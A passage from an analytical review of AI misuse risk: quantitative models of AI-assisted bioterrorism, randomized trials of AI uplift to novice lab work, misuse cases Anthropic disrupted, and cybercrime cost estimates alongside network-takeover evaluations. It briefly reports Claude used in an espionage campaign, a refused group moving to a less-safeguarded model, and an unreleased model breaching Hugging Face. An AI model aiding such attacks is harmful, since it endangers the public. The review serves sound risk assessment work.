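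| Yearly chance with both AI levels | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, baseline | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) |
| Expected deaths a year with both AI levels | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

Righetti's figures therefore imply 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. The baseline of 0.15% a year fits the historical record, but the record is weak evidence for it, because 80 years without an epidemic of this kind would have a probability of 89% at that rate and 45% even at 1% a year.

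AI also changes who the likely attacker is. With the central values, biology PhDs account for about three quarters of the baseline risk, although they are less than a thousandth of the people counted. In the AI scenario, their share falls to about a fifth and science graduates account for about 60%, a shift consistent with Amodei's worry about untrained attackers.

The scenario assumes that *O* stays the same, even though one of the two capability levels is about planning. Righetti reasons that AI would make planning easier but would also bring in less able people, and that these effects roughly cancel. Righetti also doubles *R* for everyone without a PhD, assuming that more people would try if they knew they had a better chance. Without that doubling, the central values give a yearly probability of about 0.7% rather than 1.1%. Three reviewers declined to raise *R*, one of them because it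 seemed "too speculative".

The reviewers' agreement is only partly reassuring, because they had read Righetti's reasoning and numbers before giving their own, which probably pulled them toward the same answers. They also differed widely, and for some parameters one reviewer's 90% interval did not overlap another's. Taken separately, the six subject experts expected AI to add much less harm. Their median rose from 5,000 expected deaths a year to 7,000, an increase of 2,000 instead of 12,000. A difference between medians is unreliable with so few people, but the gap is large. One reviewer did not expect AI to solve a lone attacker's technical problems, and another thought the cost of materials would cap the increase.

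In a further scenario, AI also helps to find more dangerous viruses. The yearly probability rises only a little more, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000 a year, mainly because Righetti raises the average epidemic's death toll from 2.5 million to 10 million. The subject experts were more pessimistic than Righetti about this scenario, and their median estimate was 68,000 expected deaths a year.

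### The larger survey

A 2025 survey by Bridget Williams and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, which Righetti helped to run, covered 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters who had not seen Righetti's estimates. They answered questions about most of the steps in the model: how long a lone attacker would persist, how likely a PhD or a science graduate would be to make a virus, whether a graduate could get the necessary genetic material, how many people would try in 2026, and how many would die if an epidemic began.

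According to Righetti, the survey respondents' median overall probability was about 0.3% a year at baseline and about 2% in the AI scenario most like the one with both capability levels. These figures are about twice Righetti's own, which Righetti suggests is partly because the survey also counted epidemics that begin with laboratory accidents.

Both approaches put the baseline at a few tenths of a percent a year or less, and in both, AI multiplies it by about seven. They aren't fully independent, because Righetti used the survey's answers on persistence and laboratory success as evidence for the model's parameters, though without having seen the survey's overall figures when making the estimate. The medians also don't show how divided respondents were on whether anyone already knows of a virus design that could cause an epidemic. One cluster was confident that such a design exists, and the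 other was doubtful. Righetti gave those answers little weight, partly because some respondents had misread the question.

All these increases are conditional on the new capabilities arriving without new protections. The survey's respondents thought that compulsory screening of DNA orders could meaningfully reduce a novice's chance of getting the material. Righetti expects that filtering a model's output, removing dangerous information from its training data and limiting who can use it would reduce the risk substantially, but does not estimate by how much.

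### How many people want to cause an epidemic?

*R* is the weakest estimate in the model because laboratory trials can test how much AI helps a novice but can't count the people who secretly want to start a plague.

There are good reasons to think that people who would attempt a biological attack are extremely rare. Bombs and guns are easier to use and suit most terrorists' aims better. A contagious virus would also kill the attacker's own side, which may be why al-Qaeda and the Islamic State had their scientists work on chemical weapons and anthrax instead. COVID-19 showed what a pandemic can do, yet it does not seem to have made either group more interested in biological weapons. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, says in Transformer that the first question about terrorism should be why there is so little of it. The United States trains nearly 10,000 biology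 and biomedical PhDs a year, and almost none of them have attacked anyone with a pathogen.

The opposing argument is that a few unusual people might want to start an epidemic. Some doomsday cults, radical environmentalists and people who think human life should end have beliefs that could justify one, and researchers have found members of such groups discussing pathogens online with approval. A lone attacker has fewer comrades to protect from the disease. The low rate of past attacks also may not last, because one attack can inspire others. And, as Kaufman argues, the record can't include attacks that nobody was yet able to carry out.

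To turn these arguments into a rate, Righetti compared several kinds of evidence. One database of attempts to get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons includes 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 in which people pursued a biological agent other than a toxin. Rose Hadshar reviewed case studies to look for people who might have chosen an epidemic agent if they could have made one. She found one strong case, Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones since 1970. Righetti also considered mass shootings, serial killings and pilots who crash their planes on purpose, and assumed that all of these are at least ten times as common as attempts to cause an epidemic.

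The final rates look high compared with this evidence. If they apply to everyone in each group, between two and three people worldwide begin a serious attempt every year. For science graduates alone, the rate implies about 18 attempts in 30 years, while Righetti's reading of the record suggests roughly two. Unrecorded attempts could explain the difference. For example, only about eight incidents involving the poison ricin have become public in the United States this century, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intend to use it. Secret attempts may well be common, but the estimate depends heavily on how many there are.

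Part of the discrepancy looks like a mistake. The main text gives a rate of 32 plots to kill American presidents per 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million, and uses this as a guide to how often people would try to cause an epidemic. But 32 plots among about 175 million adults over almost 80 years is about *one* per 400 million person-years, which is the figure in Righetti's appendix. The appendix's overall estimate is one serious attempt per billion people per year, about one-thirtieth of the rate the model uses for science graduates.

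This matters more for the additional harm than for the baseline, because PhDs account for most of the baseline. If the appendix is right about everyone without a PhD and the other parameters stay the same, the central values give a baseline probability of about 0.12% a year and less than 0.3% in the AI scenario. The increase shrinks from almost 1 percentage point to less than 0.2 percentage points.

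Among the reviewers, however, the median superforecaster gave a range for science graduates about three times higher than Righetti's. With estimates this far apart, and no obvious way to collect better data outside the intelligence agencies, *R* could plausibly be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

Righetti and Amodei also disagree about who is likely to attempt an attack. Amodei expects trained scientists to be unusually unlikely to try, whereas Righetti gives biology PhDs ten times the rate of other science graduates, because they know more about the possibility and have a better chance of success. (The FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher.) Four reviewers thought that technical training makes radicalization less likely, and two argued the opposite. This disagreement has a limited effect on the estimate of additional harm,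 which depends mainly on how many untrained people would try. If PhDs have the same rate as other science graduates, the baseline falls to about 0.05% a year, but the AI scenario still comes to about 0.9%.

### What monitoring has found

AI companies can see some of what people ask their models to do, which might give a more direct view of intent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, with biological misuse as one of seven areas. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that the company banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards in response to five biological cases. The physician Céline Gounder describes them in *Anthropic report* (2026):

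- A group with ties to a military research institute wanted help with a grant application for work that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily or cause more harm.
- A scientist in a country where Anthropic does not allow access to its Claude models spent weeks on adapting H5N1 bird flu to spread between people.
- A researcher used Claude to write a funding application for altering orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, so that they could better evade immunity.
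- A scientist with state funding built a collection of toxins from venomous animals, and described the work as a search for painkillers and antidepressants.
- A researcher redesigned lethal toxins and asked for deliberately vague descriptions of what they were.

None of these people told Claude that they wanted to hurt anyone. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company says it could not determine whether the research was legitimate, and that it acted out of caution because missing a real threat could do so much harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, called it "an incredibly nuanced situation".

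Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody can tell from these cases whether the work was connected to a state weapons program. All the pathogens are current public health threats somewhere, and armies study diseases to protect their own soldiers. To judge intent, Koblentz would want to know a researcher's publications, institution and funding, and whether the country has an active weapons program. Some users had hidden their location or worked through intermediaries, which could be a sign of secret weapons work, but scientists who just wanted the best available tool would have done the same.

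In a separate 30-day check of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions", Anthropic found roughly 35 biological research efforts. Most were normal civilian science. Some had notable potential for other uses, but the company did not say how many.

The cases are weak evidence about *R*, because we would expect to see similar cases whether or not any of these scientists had a weapon in mind. They also come from one company, which chose them as its most notable cases and can't see what people do with other models. When Claude refused the chikungunya group's request, the group took it to a model with weaker safeguards, and Anthropic has not said whether that model helped.

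The five cases are more informative about the kind of user who has drawn attention so far. All of them involved working scientists, some with state or military connections, and none involved an untrained loner being coached through a first experiment. Loners may be rare, or existing filters may turn them away before their requests become notable. Either way, most of the users Anthropic caught are not the kind of people in Righetti's model.

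### What the lone-attacker model leaves out

Righetti excludes states, larger organized groups and agents that don't spread between people, and says the result is therefore better seen as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI at these capability levels. The model does leave out those sources of risk, but the true total could still be lower than the result because the estimate for lone attackers could itself be too high, and *R* gives a specific reason to suspect that it is.

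The focus is on lone attackers because AI might change their prospects the most. A state can already make dangerous viruses, and the earlier panel of 12 experts gave moderately capable groups a 40–50% chance of success without any new AI. If a group would probably succeed anyway, a chatbot can't add much to its chances. But most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about sophisticated actors than novices. They thought a disgruntled virologist with AI would be more likely to succeed than a random person who wanted to cause harm.

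These views conflict less than they seem to, because skilled attackers can be the larger danger in total even if novices gain more from AI. But AI could also help skilled people make something worse than they could have made without it, and the lone-attacker model touches on this only in its scenario about finding new viruses.

The most awkward omission from Righetti's estimate is organized groups, because Aum Shinrikyo, the only strong historical example of the motive, was a large group. Such a group has more money, labor and patience than one person, so Righetti's figures for persistence and laboratory success don't apply to it. But groups are also easier to infiltrate, and in one American study, lone plotters went undetected for much longer on average than terrorist groups.

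Righetti has a stronger argument for leaving out most non-contagious attacks. Between 1970 and 2019, terrorist attacks with biological agents killed nine people. Reaching 1,000 expected deaths a year would take more than ten attacks a year that each killed more than 100 people, and defenses would surely tighten after the first few. The exception is an industrial-scale anthrax attack. In 1993, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a large release over Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. Righetti thinks only a well-funded group could do this, which puts it outside the model, though the death toll would be well within the range that an epidemic could cause.

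## Does laboratory work still stop would-be attackers?

Anyone who wants to start an epidemic has to make the agent first, and a chatbot supplies only text. It can't buy equipment, obtain materials or supply the manual skill a beginner lacks. This is the best argument against ranking biological misuse first, because someone can accept every claim about how deadly a pandemic could be and still deny that AI makes one much more likely.

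### One hard step

In this invented example, the attacker's overall chance is again the product of the chances at each stage.

| Stage | Without AI | AI helps with the easier stages | AI helps with the hardest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Getting materials and equipment | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Routine laboratory work | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| The hardest laboratory step | 2% | 2% | 20% |
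| Release | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **All stages** | **0.12%** | **0.27%** | **1.2%** |

Perfect planning and much better routine work together only about double the attacker's overall chance of success, which stays below 1 in 300. Help with the hardest step alone raises the original chance tenfold. Help with any one stage can multiply the overall chance by at most 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance of completing that stage without AI. This limit is 1.25 for planning and 50 for the hardest step.

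So an AI model that is very good at steps people could mostly do already adds very little to the overall chance of success. Critics of the biological ranking think this describes chatbots. Their argument depends on AI not raising the chance of success at the hardest step, and it weakens quickly if that chance rises. Even at 20%, the hardest step would still limit the overall chance, and getting materials, at 30%, would limit it almost as much.

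Multiplying like this can also make a barrier look stronger than it is. The chance at each stage has to cover every attempt a person makes before giving up. Someone with a 2% chance per try who makes fifty independent tries has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. People who get through one difficult stage also tend to be more likely than average to get through the next.

### The Active Site trial

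The best test of the argument so far is a randomized trial that Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half were studying a biological science. Righetti, who built the lone-attacker model, was a senior author.

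The organizers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using AI. Over eight weeks they had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, where they worked alone toward set goals. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them protocols, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

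The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. At the start, these included Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week.

There were five tasks. The three core ones were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus that can't replicate by itself. Together they stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the completion rates:

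| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only nine people finished all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few people succeeding, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

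AI looks more helpful in the results for single steps. Participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 monitored points and finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded at that task, compared with 63% of the others, a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a model they chose after seeing the results, and estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect is therefore unlikely for the models of that summer, but a modest one is quite plausible. Righetti's "AI Lab Coach" would have to add 10 percentage points to novices' success with a harder virus. Active Site found a drop of 1.4 points, and its results would be hard to reconcile with a true gain of 10.

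The trial also showed that people who succeeded at cloning were more likely to succeed at virus production. If the two were independent, we would expect about four people across the two groups to manage both, but nine did. A risk model that multiplies average success rates will therefore underestimate how many people complete every step.

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), had results in the same direction but was very small. The researchers asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. On the first attempt, three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. A difference of two people could easily be due to chance, and experts helped anyone who got stuck.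 The researchers had dropped a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, partly because it kept telling volunteers to press a red button that their machines didn't have.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

By 2025, AI models were beating experts on written tests of the same kind of knowledge. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A natural explanation for the poor laboratory results was that the work required tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey badly. The participants seemed to agree, since both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows what a technique looks like.

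In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND challenged part of this explanation. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back to the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. They focused on a part of the cloning task that needs no manual skill, which was working out on a computer which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them.

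The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials because they had asked for them. Only 12 of the 56 completed the task, so most appeared to have failed at the hands-on work. But many of the 56 had asked for both right and wrong pieces, and the notebooks showed that they went on to use the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted again by what people used in their last attempt and found that only 29 had a combination and a method that could have worked. The success rate among those 29 was 41%, roughly twice the 21% implied by the original count.

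The transcripts showed that the models often gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues also reported that the models often produced wrong sequences for this task. They found that people with AI sent in their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but asked for the right materials no more often.

This matters because a better chatbot will change little if novices fail for lack of practice, but it may remove the obstacle if they fail because the chatbot told them to use the wrong thing. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models have already partly removed that obstacle, since they no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope much better with badly written prompts.

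The reanalysis doesn't show that good advice would have helped many more people complete all three core tasks. If all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had made the right choices and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of them would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose well were likely to be more capable in other ways. And only 14 people in the group produced the virus, a separate task for which the organizers supplied the DNA. Perfect advice about cloning alone could therefore have raised the success rate for all three tasks to 18% at most. Bad advice may have hurt participants in virus production too, but the reanalysis of the cloning task can't show that.

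### Is tacit knowledge a lasting barrier?

The fullest case that tacit knowledge is a barrier comes from past weapons programs. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University examined the Soviet, American, Iraqi and South African programs and Aum Shinrikyo. She argues that their main difficulty was usually a lack of skill rather than information. The necessary skills belonged to particular people and teams and were hard to transfer, even between laboratories in the same program that shared their documents. Secrecy made this worse by separating specialists who needed to learn from one another.

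In December 2024, Aidan Peppin and colleagues were similarly reassuring about AI in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They judged that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, and that much of the research claiming otherwise was speculative or methodologically weak. The early trials gave them some support. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet, and a RAND exercise that found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old.

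SecureBio replied to the general argument in October 2026 with *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, in which Jia, Bostock and Mak object that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner needs days with supervision, or weeks without it, to learn the basic manual techniques; weeks to months to learn to carry out a whole procedure and recognize common failures; months to years to learn to adapt a procedure to local conditions; and years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier for novices, but claim that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills.

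The Active Site trial supports Jia and colleagues at the easy end of this range. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult without a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it using only the internet. Some of Jia and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. They cite the 131,500 biology degrees American universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international competition in engineering organisms each year. These students generally have teachers, teammates and well-run laboratories, which is close to the help Ouagrham-Gormley says a secret program lacks.

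The two sides also have different weapons in mind. Many of the state programs' problems came from trying to make large, stable and reliable stocks for an army. A contagious agent multiplies on its own, so someone who wants to start an epidemic could skip part of that work. This is a good reason not to apply the history of state programs directly to a lone attacker, but it doesn't establish that foundational skills are enough. SecureBio's argument depends mostly on that claim, which researchers can't responsibly test in public. The low completion rates for cloning and virus production suggest that eight weeks of practice is too little for most people, even when they are given all the materials.

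### What newer models can do

Later evidence shows the same gap between knowing how to do something and being able to do it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on tasks done entirely on a computer. Those with AI answered about 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. AI made no clear difference on one test of long written answers in virology.

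*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial of attack planning, run by Amazon. In the trial, 527 people with limited training planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with an unreleased model and others with only the internet. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. In biology, where 139 people took part, the model gave no "material" uplift. The model gave material uplift only for radiological attacks, and Amazon added safeguards in that area before release. For AI-assisted biological plans, the expert panels' lowest average estimate of the chance of causing mass casualties was 2.6%.

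That result is reassuring, but less so than it sounds. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, amount to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appear both when people used AI from the start and when they used it to revise an existing plan. A model could help quite a lot without meeting all three criteria. The participants also only wrote plans, so the study did not test whether AI helps people carry out laboratory work.

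AI may be more useful to people who already have the manual skill that novices lack. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the developer's published report on the model's abilities and safety tests) describes a trial with PhD-level biologists. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on the task and those with only the internet scored 0.37, though even the best plans weren't fully workable. It is unclear how much AI would help such people in a laboratory, because the published laboratory trials have tested beginners. METR calls for trials with experts but expects them to be substantially harder to run.

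AI models still have trouble with expert judgment. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (*LabBench*, September 2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics and asked them what the laboratory should do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, which the researchers based on what the laboratory actually decided. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. But a one-sentence hint often brought out the knowledge they needed, so this weakness may not last, and it matters less to someone copying a known procedure than to someone inventing a new one.

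Chan and colleagues conclude from the literature up to September 2026 that AI mainly helps with digital tasks and that physical work remains a substantial barrier. But they cite one analysis that found current models could accurately guide a user through making a live human virus. The mid-2025 models failed to provide accurate guidance, and only another trial could show what novices would do with it.

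### Letting a robot do the work

Robots could also supply the manual skill that an attacker lacks. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a robot assembled DNA by following instructions written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high. BioMARS, which combines AI models with a two-armed robot, wrote its own procedures for growing cells, spotted errors as it carried them out, and got results comparable to manual work. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an international expert survey of the evidence, warned that partial automation could spread laboratory skills whose scarcity has so far held back weapons development.

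In the invented chain, a good enough robot would raise the probability of success at both laboratory stages at once. That would be far more serious than a better chatbot, and it could happen even if AI never learned to teach tacit knowledge.

For now, though, automation mostly replaces the need for skill with a need for access. An attacker would have to buy suitable machines and keep them running, or send the work to a laboratory whose owners can ask what it is for. Someone still has to supply the right materials. Demonstrations by research groups on chosen tasks are also weak evidence of how a robot would perform for a beginner working alone. A lone attacker with the $7,500 budget in Amazon's scenario probably couldn't afford such equipment, but a well-funded group might, and prices tend to fall.

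### From a harmless task to a real attack

Researchers can't safely ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that even a study of AI help with weapons could violate national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. So researchers give volunteers harmless tasks that require similar skills, and hope the results also apply to dangerous ones.

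In some respects the Active Site trial was easier than a real attack. Participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, and they didn't have to hide their work. The organizers simplified the cloning task and didn't require anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. The virus was simpler to make than influenza. Some of the people who finished all three core tasks would surely have failed at a real attack.

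But a real attacker would also have advantages. The participants had to stop after eight weeks and couldn't study at home or ask anybody for help. A determined person could keep going for a year, which is when most of the few successes come in Righetti's model. Many people in the AI group also used it poorly, and 40% never uploaded a picture to a model. However, people who used the models more didn't do better at cell culture, so heavier use alone might not have helped. METR says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in real life.

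A trial like this is therefore better at measuring the difference AI makes than at measuring anyone's chance of carrying out an attack. If AI had tripled the success rate on the harmless tasks, it would be reasonable to expect a substantial improvement on harder ones too. But the 5–7% success rate itself doesn't apply to harder tasks, and it is not an estimate of how many novices could make a pandemic virus. A null result for the models of mid-2025 is also weak evidence about those of late 2026.

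In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the trial's results came out. The median respondent expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated the beginners the most, with medians of 30% and 40%.

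Most of the 65 people who answered a second survey did not change their view of the danger much. Their median probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of them left their forecast unchanged. They also expected only 7% of an AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models. They hadn't seen the reanalysis, which gives some reason to think 7% is too low.

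Respondents also considered a hypothetical trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeed. Their median estimate of the probability of an outbreak rose to 0.7%, about double the original, even though AI had made novices five times as likely to succeed. The definition of an outbreak includes laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and novices who learn to make a virus would still have to want to release one.

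## How much harm does AI-assisted cyber misuse do, and how bad could it get?

Turning advice into a cyberattack takes no laboratory work. An AI model can write the attack software and, working as an agent, use it. The targets are already online, and criminals attack them every day with or without AI, so any estimate of what AI adds has to start from the harm those criminals already do.

### What cybercrime costs

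Published estimates of the yearly cost of cybercrime run from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, reviewed 27 of them for GovAI. They dismiss the largest, a RAND figure of $22.5 trillion, because it would amount to about 22% of the world economy. (Another of RAND's models treats every asset as exposed to attack, cornfields included.) Their own estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It has three parts:

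| Part | Yearly cost | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and repair costs of businesses and public bodies | $200 billion | UK government survey of 2,180 businesses |
| Losses of individuals | $200 billion | US survey of about 10,000 adults |
| Spending on defense | $100 billion | Market research |

In the British survey, 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the past year. Of those, 16% had suffered some damage, and their worst incident had cost £8,260 on average. That comes to about $726 per British business with employees. Lukosiute and colleagues multiply this by 3 to allow for other incidents, by 1.43 million businesses, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to scale from the British economy to the world's. The product is about $180 billion, which they round to $200 billion.

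The multiplier of 3 is a guess. Businesses that noticed any attacks averaged about 20 a year, so the right multiplier could be anywhere from 1, if only the worst attack cost money, to 20, if they all cost the same. The business total would then be between $60 billion and $1.2 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues chose a number near the bottom of the range because a single bad incident probably accounts for much of a year's damage.

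The American survey covered six kinds of crime against individuals, which cost the average adult $49 a year, including $38 from bank and credit card fraud. To include other crimes, Lukosiute and colleagues divide by 30%, the six kinds' share of complaints to the FBI in 2019. But they also report that this share had fallen to 14% by 2024, as investment and cryptocurrency scams grew. With the newer figure, the same calculation gives about $440 billion for individuals and raises the grand total to around $740 billion, which is still inside their interval.

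Three market research firms estimate that worldwide security spending in 2024 was between $155 billion and $244 billion. To estimate the cost of defense, Lukosiute and colleagues take $200 billion and halve it, because some of that money pays for cleaning up after attacks, which the business figure already includes.

So a large part of the $500 billion is fraud, and another part is spending on security. Lukosiute and colleagues include fraud because thieves often turn stolen data into money by defrauding the people it belongs to. They leave out stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations, lost trust in online services, harm to national security, and deaths. They also leave out the harm to people whom gangs force to commit the fraud. According to UN estimates they cite, about 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia may be working in scam centers against their will. AI could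 reduce the demand for this labor by doing the work more cheaply, or increase it by making each captive more profitable. Lukosiute and colleagues think the harms they couldn't price may well exceed the ones they could.

### A rise that nobody could see

If AI increased the total by 20%, it would add $100 billion a year, roughly the low end of OpenAI's "hundreds of billions." If spending on defense stayed the same, actual losses would have to rise by 25% to produce that increase. An increase of only 0.2% would add $1 billion. Slightly better phishing messages and slightly faster gangs would be enough to cause that, without any new kind of attack.

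Nobody could find such an increase in the data, because the uncertainty about the current total is nine times as large. Annual sources have problems too. The FBI's complaint center recorded $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, but many victims never report anything. The center's head said that its 2016 complaints represented only 10–12% of American victims. If the reporting rate rose from 10% to 12%, recorded losses would rise by a fifth even if crime stayed the same. Scaled up to the world, the FBI figure implies losses of $630 billion if victims report one crime in ten and $70 billion if they report nine in ten.

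Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching for indirect signs instead, such as traces of AI-written code in malware, talk on criminal forums, and changes in whom scam operations hire. A standing panel of specialists would then judge whether AI had increased the damage from each kind of crime.

This weakens the argument that cyber misuse should come first because its harm is already here. Cybercrime is certainly doing harm now, but nobody has measured AI's share of it. However, AI could already be adding tens of billions of dollars a year to its cost without any official statistic showing it.

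### What attackers and models have done

There is direct evidence that attackers use AI. In November 2025, Anthropic described what it called the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. The attackers had Claude search their victims' databases, pick out proprietary information and sort it by intelligence value. Europol has reported criminals using AI for fraud. In 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models breached Hugging Face, though this is better evidence of what a model can do than of how criminals use the models available to them.

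It is harder to say how much these attackers gained. Skilled spies broke into networks and sorted through stolen files long before 2025, so the additional harm is only what these attackers couldn't have done, or wouldn't have had time to do, without Claude.

Controlled tests are better evidence of ability. Anterola and colleagues collected results from a simulated company network in which an AI agent must complete 32 steps in sequence to take control.

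| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

(GPT-4o had a tenth of the computing budget of the others. An earlier evaluation of Mythos Preview had found 3 takeovers in 10.)

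Ten attempts each are too few to establish that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's two successes are consistent with a true rate from 3% to 56%, and Mythos Preview's six with a rate from 26% to 88%. But the change from no takeovers to some is clear enough, and Anterola and colleagues propose that developers strengthen their safeguards at that point. A tenfold larger computing budget improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off, so a model that fails every time on one budget might succeed on a larger one.

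The agents always start from the same point of entry on the same network, so these scores are not the odds of success against a real company.

The April results also understate what the best models can do by December. OpenAI has since put GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity. Anterola and colleagues report that a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal. A model that meets either condition should do better on the simulated network than GPT-5.5 did.

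### SaferAI's nine models

Getting from test scores to harm requires estimating what criminals would do with the abilities those tests measure. The most detailed attempt is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization SaferAI. It presents risk models for nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs, through ransomware against small and large companies, to the disruption of infrastructure by a state.

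Each risk model follows Murray and colleagues' general method, which multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. They first estimated these numbers from threat reports and past cases, assuming attackers made little or no use of AI. Then they asked how each number would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve security problems of a given difficulty from two standard tests, Cybench and BountyBench.

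Nine security experts answered these questions for one of the nine models, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. They gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. For the other models, Murray and colleagues had language models play the part of the experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of 2025 increased expected harm. It rose significantly further if AI could reliably solve every problem in both tests. The increase did not come mainly from any one of the four numbers, and AI did not consistently help amateurs more than professionals. (Righetti's model of biological attacks, by contrast, has untrained people gaining far more than experts.)

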